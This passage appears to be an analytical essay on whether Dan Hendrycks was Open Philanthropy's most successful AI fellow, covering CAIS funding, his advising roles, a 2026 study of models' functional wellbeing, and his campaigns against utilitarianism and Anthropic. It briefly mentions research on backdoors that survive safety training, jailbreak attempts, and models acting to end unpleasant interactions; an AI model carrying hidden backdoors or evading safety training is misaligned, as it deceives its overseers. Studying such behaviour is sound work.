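The amounts come from Open Philanthropy's grant pages, beginning with *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, and the February date comes from Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. The total is more than fifty times the average cost of a fellow in Hendrycks's class, and more than Open Philanthropy spent on all five classes of the fellowship combined.

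Nearly nine-tenths of the money was general support, which a recipient may spend on any of its work. The fellowship had similarly let Hendrycks decide what to work on. Open Philanthropy mentioned research and field-building when it described CAIS in November 2022, and had added advocacy by April 2023, a month before the extinction statement.

An exit grant is a last grant that gives the recipient time to find other funders. Open Philanthropy expected this one to cover about a year of CAIS's operations, but did not explain why it was ending its support. No explanation from CAIS is known either.

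The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was also an early funder of CAIS, and may at first have given more than Open Philanthropy. FTX paid CAIS at least $6.5 million in 2022, before going bankrupt that November, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). That is more than Open Philanthropy's first grant. It is unclear how much came through the FTX Future Fund, the exchange's main fund for causes such as AI safety. CAIS was running its course and its first competitions before Open Philanthropy's general support arrived, so FTX money may well have paid for some of them.

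On 25 October 2023, FTX asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena to obtain details of the payments to CAIS and any related contracts, as part of its inquiry into money that had left the company before the collapse. It is unclear how the inquiry ended or whether CAIS had to return any of the money. No public evidence connects the request to the exit grant, which came in the same month.

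Even less is known about CAIS's funding since 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc* lists $1.6 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round. The recipient was the CAIS Action Fund, a related organisation that sponsored SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The entry carries a warning that it needs attention. CAIS also asks the public for donations. US charities don't generally have to publish their donors' names, so CAIS's main funders may have been people or foundations that have never announced their gifts.

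### From adviser to critic

In July 2023 Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI, with Hendrycks as its safety adviser. The CAIS newsletter, which Hendrycks edited, had recently warned that a new company from Musk would intensify competition and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks had then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to handle safety, and xAI had begun recruiting him.

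Hendrycks told TIME that he stood by the warning and still considered competitive pressure the largest risk factor. He expected xAI to become a leading company whether or not he joined, and preferred to be there to advise it. To avoid a conflict of interest, he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares. That removed the financial conflict, though an adviser may still become reluctant to criticise a company publicly if he could lose access by doing so. He later advised Scale AI, which partnered with CAIS on Humanity's Last Exam, and reportedly Meta.

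He continued to direct CAIS, which by 2026 was offering an introductory course with the online education company Coursera and still running its compute cluster. The 2021 paper had suggested teaching models what people find pleasant, while a paper that Hendrycks and twenty co-authors published in April 2026 examined what AI models themselves seem to like and dislike. CAIS's *Work overview* page features the 2026 paper first among its research.

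The researchers measured what they call functional wellbeing in several independent ways, and found that the measures agreed more closely in larger models. Insults and attempts to break a model's safety rules lowered its score, while kindness and creative work raised it. Models also tried to end bad experiences when they could. The researchers don't conclude that the models are conscious. The agreement between the measures suggests that they track something consistent in how models behave, but a model could learn consistent preferences from human writing without feeling anything.

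Hendrycks didn't take this as a reason to put AI systems first. In *Suicidal Compassion* (September 2026), he warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs.

His work as an adviser ended two months later. On 18 November 2026 he appeared on a panel at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, where the moderator, Michael Barbaro, said that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks called there for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He may have left because it would have been awkward to advise the companies while asking governments to stop the companies' main work, but this is a guess.

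The pause he described would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models. Meanwhile, they would make those models more reliable, fix backdoors and other weaknesses, and help patch critical infrastructure. Much of this work was in the 2021 technical programme, including the cybersecurity work that CAIS had mostly not pursued in its early years.

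Hendrycks had changed his view of how to get it done. He told the audience that he used to favour narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years, so governments would need "a more blunt intervention". Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would require a surveillance state. Pausing only the largest training runs would require less monitoring than he suggested, because those runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide. His objection would become stronger if better methods let people train equally powerful models on much less hardware.

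## Was this the fellowship's greatest success?

Nobody seems to have argued in print that Hendrycks's award was the fellowship's greatest success. Open Philanthropy listed its fellows without ranking them, and there is no known evaluation of the programme. *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), an online profile that calls Hendrycks the most influential and most controversial voice in AI safety, mentions the fellowship only as one of two sources of support for his doctorate. The award's reputation is based on what he did afterwards, which doesn't show that the award succeeded, because he could have done very well without owing much to the fellowship.

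### The case for the award

Open Philanthropy chose Hendrycks in his second year as a doctoral student and probably spent less than $230,000 on him. Within four months he and his co-authors had released ETHICS and MMLU, and within sixteen months they had published the research agenda. Two years after the award, he had finished his doctorate and was starting CAIS.

Hendrycks's later work at CAIS is the strongest part of the case. By the end of 2023, CAIS had created a course, set up a free compute cluster and published the extinction statement. TIME reported that year that he spent part of his time trying to get more people to work on safety. A grantmaker that wants to build a field can hardly hope for more from a student than an organisation that trains and equips other researchers. The fellowship also cost little compared with the millions that Open Philanthropy later gave CAIS.

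Open Philanthropy also backed Hendrycks early, in 2020. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes him as a 2023 fellow of its AI2050 programme, and by 2023 developers were already using MMLU and CAIS was running. Open Philanthropy was not his first backer, though, since the Future of Life Institute had already helped pay for ImageNet-C.

### How other fellows compare

At least five other fellows could also be considered the fellowship's greatest success. The third column of the table is based on the profiles Open Philanthropy published for the 2018, 2020 and 2022 classes.

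| Fellow | Class | Work when chosen | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Brown | 2018 | Libratus, the first AI to beat top humans at no-limit poker | Reasoning models at OpenAI, including o1 |
| Ethan Perez | 2020 | Training models to answer questions that people cannot | Safety research at Anthropic, including work on backdoors that survive safety training |
| Peter Henderson | 2020 | Robust decision-making systems, and machine learning in law and government | Professor at Princeton, working on AI safety, law and policy |
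| Stanislav Fort | 2020 | The science of deep learning and its uses in physics | Co-founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws |
| Adam Gleave | 2022 | Strategies that make other AI agents fail | Co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research |

Brown probably did more than any other fellow to advance what AI can do. He helped develop models that reason at length before they answer, an approach other companies soon adopted. But Open Philanthropy ran the fellowship as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI, so it might not count faster progress as a success.

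Perez has at least as good a claim as Hendrycks to being the fellowship's greatest success in safety research. Much of his work is directly about how language models misbehave, whereas Hendrycks's best-known benchmark mostly measures capability. Gleave is also a serious candidate. When Open Philanthropy chose him, he was investigating whether AI systems that outplay humans can still lose to strange strategies. He and his colleagues later showed that such systems can, by beating KataGo, which plays Go better than any person.

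Hendrycks does better on policy and institutions. No other fellow in the table has done anything as prominent as the extinction statement, although Henderson's work on law may be more useful to someone drafting a rule. Gleave also founded a safety organisation, but he became a fellow in the fifth year of his PhD, so the award can have paid for very little of his training. Fort's company does the kind of defensive security work that the 2021 agenda proposed and that CAIS mostly did not do in its early years.

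Hendrycks is near the top for safety research, policy and institutions, and none of the other five is strong in all three. He would be a sensible choice for the fellow with the broadest influence on AI safety. But this comparison covers only six of the forty fellows, all fairly well known, and it favours those whose work attracts public attention. Among forty strong students, at least one was also likely to do extremely well even if the fellowship had changed nothing.

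### What the award changed

The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Ranking fellows by this effect can give a very different order from ranking them by achievement. Suppose one fellow's career is worth 100 units of what the funder values, and would have been worth 99 without the award. Another's is worth 20, but would have been worth 10. The first fellow's career is worth five times as much, but the award added ten times as much value to the second's.

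Hendrycks's work through September 2020 seems to have depended little on the fellowship. He had written GELU, the out-of-distribution baseline and ImageNet-C before the award. ETHICS came out three months after the award and fits the plans in his profile as a new fellow, so he had almost certainly begun it without the fellowship. The same is probably true of MMLU, because collecting thousands of questions by hand takes time. If the stipend started with the new academic year, he had received hardly any of the money when he released MMLU in September.

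Hendrycks's interest in safety also predates the fellowship. According to *The Prophet from Missouri*, he took part in 80,000 Hours, a career-advice programme linked to effective altruism, while at the University of Chicago. There he met Bastian Stern, who advised him to go into AI because of its existential risks. Stern later worked at Open Philanthropy. The subtitle of Scharfenberg's (2023) Boston Globe profile, *Dan Hendrycks wants to save us from an AI catastrophe*, describes Hendrycks as an evangelical turned computer scientist.

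Perez has a similar story. 80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez* recounts that he became interested in AI safety through the organisation's website and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, while he was re-examining his faith. One-on-one advice from 80,000 Hours then helped him think about his career. He was especially drawn to a proposal to get reliable answers to questions that people can't answer alone by having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. 80,000 Hours has an obvious reason to publicise such stories, but it seems more likely than the fellowship to have changed both men's direction.

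Without the award, Hendrycks would most likely have stayed at Berkeley and worked on the same subjects. He had a National Science Foundation fellowship, and his adviser had a large Open Philanthropy grant that could pay for students. The second fellowship may have given him more freedom to choose projects or more time away from teaching, but he already had a good deal of each.

The community probably added little. The pandemic made it harder to meet, and most of his class worked on other things. Frances Ding, one of the fellows whose interests were closer to his, was already at Berkeley with the same adviser. None of his three co-authors on the 2021 agenda was a fellow.

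His relationship with Open Philanthropy may have mattered more. Open Philanthropy had known Hendrycks for two and a half years when it made its first grant to CAIS, which could have made it more willing to give a large sum to a new organisation with a young director. But it could have learned about him from Steinhardt, Stern or his papers, and FTX gave CAIS millions without having had him as a fellow. At most, the fellowship may have made the first grant somewhat larger or quicker.

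Hendrycks has said little about this. *The Prophet from Missouri* reports that he told the Boston Globe in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was his organisation's "primary funder", but he was referring to the later grants. He is not known to have said that the fellowship changed his plans.

### By whose standard?

Open Philanthropy told its fellows to do whatever they thought most likely to improve the outcome of AI. Hendrycks has done so, and by 2026 this meant publicly attacking effective altruism, the movement that helped start his career and has always been close to Open Philanthropy. He had reportedly long denied being a member.

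His September 2026 essay, *Suicidal Compassion*, is about total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings, with no special weight given to humans. If AIs turned out to be sentient, and could be happier and more numerous than people for the same resources, this view would favour giving them nearly everything. Hendrycks cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which AIs would get 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. He thinks utilitarians who had to choose between that future and human survival might gamble with survival.

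Hendrycks argues that this matters because many of the people who shape AI models hold such views. He names several people at Anthropic with ties to effective altruism, including Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarianism an insider threat and suggests that the US government could block it once AI development depends less on individual employees.

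The first half of this argument is fairly strong, because total utilitarians have trouble explaining why humans should keep resources that other beings could use better. The evidence about companies is much weaker. It consists largely of friendships, marriages and past affiliations, and the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. Having the government exclude people from jobs because of their moral philosophy would also be drastic, and the essay includes little about how to do it fairly.

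Effective altruists disagreed about the essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion. The person who started the discussion rejected the conclusion but called the article excellent and well informed. One commenter pointed out that effective altruists worry about human extinction almost obsessively, and said a utilitarian might want humans to stay in control because AIs may be incapable of wellbeing, or may suffer. They also complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, when slave owners would have disliked them too. Another commenter argued that anyone who wants a universe of happy AIs still has to solve alignment, since a misaligned system would pursue something else.

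Other objections concern Eigenism, Hendrycks's own theory, which the essay recommends as an alternative. It holds that a person should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are, which Hendrycks measures by how much information they share. Copies split the concern that a single individual would receive. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a blog post written before the essay, describes a case in which Bob is being tortured and someone makes a million copies of him, each suffering just as much. Each copy gets about a millionth of the concern, so the total barely changes, and the theory implies that making the copies was hardly bad at all.

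The post also notes that in Hendrycks's illustrative figures, a person matters to themselves about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does. Hendrycks called his numbers rough, and better ones might avoid that result, but the problem with copies comes from the theory's structure. That problem is serious for a theory meant to guide AIs, which are easy to copy. These objections don't make utilitarianism more defensible, though, and someone could share Hendrycks's worry while rejecting his solution.

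Two months later he turned to Anthropic itself. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using a reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had a larger role than its first announcement implied. CAIS wrote in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined the coalition. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026) that CAIS had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. They included Thomas Dietterich, who created ImageNet-C with Hendrycks, and Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder whom Hendrycks had emailed in 2023. Campaigners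 for a pause also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible.

According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), CAIS made more specific charges, saying that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause from its safety policy in February and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. These are better grounds for criticism than the slogan, because people can check them against the policy and the bills. But the statement doesn't compare Anthropic's safety with that of its rivals, so a reader could accept every charge and still think the others are worse. Hendrycks had also advised some of those rivals until that same day.

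How much these attacks count against the award depends on what someone thinks of AI companies. Perez, a fellow in the same class, went to work on safety at the company Hendrycks was now campaigning against. Someone who thinks safety researchers do the most good inside the leading companies will probably prefer Perez's career. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues instead that effective altruism has grown too close to the companies and that humanists should take the lead. His article is hardly an independent endorsement, since it appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that CAIS funds and Hendrycks edits.

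Hendrycks's independence could arguably also count as a success in itself. If most researchers in a field depend on one funder, they have reason to keep quiet about its mistakes and those of its friends. Open Philanthropy attached few conditions to the fellowship, and Hendrycks evidently didn't feel obliged to agree with it. But he was already independent-minded as a student, and by 2026 CAIS had gone three years without a known new grant from Open Philanthropy, so he had less to lose by speaking out.
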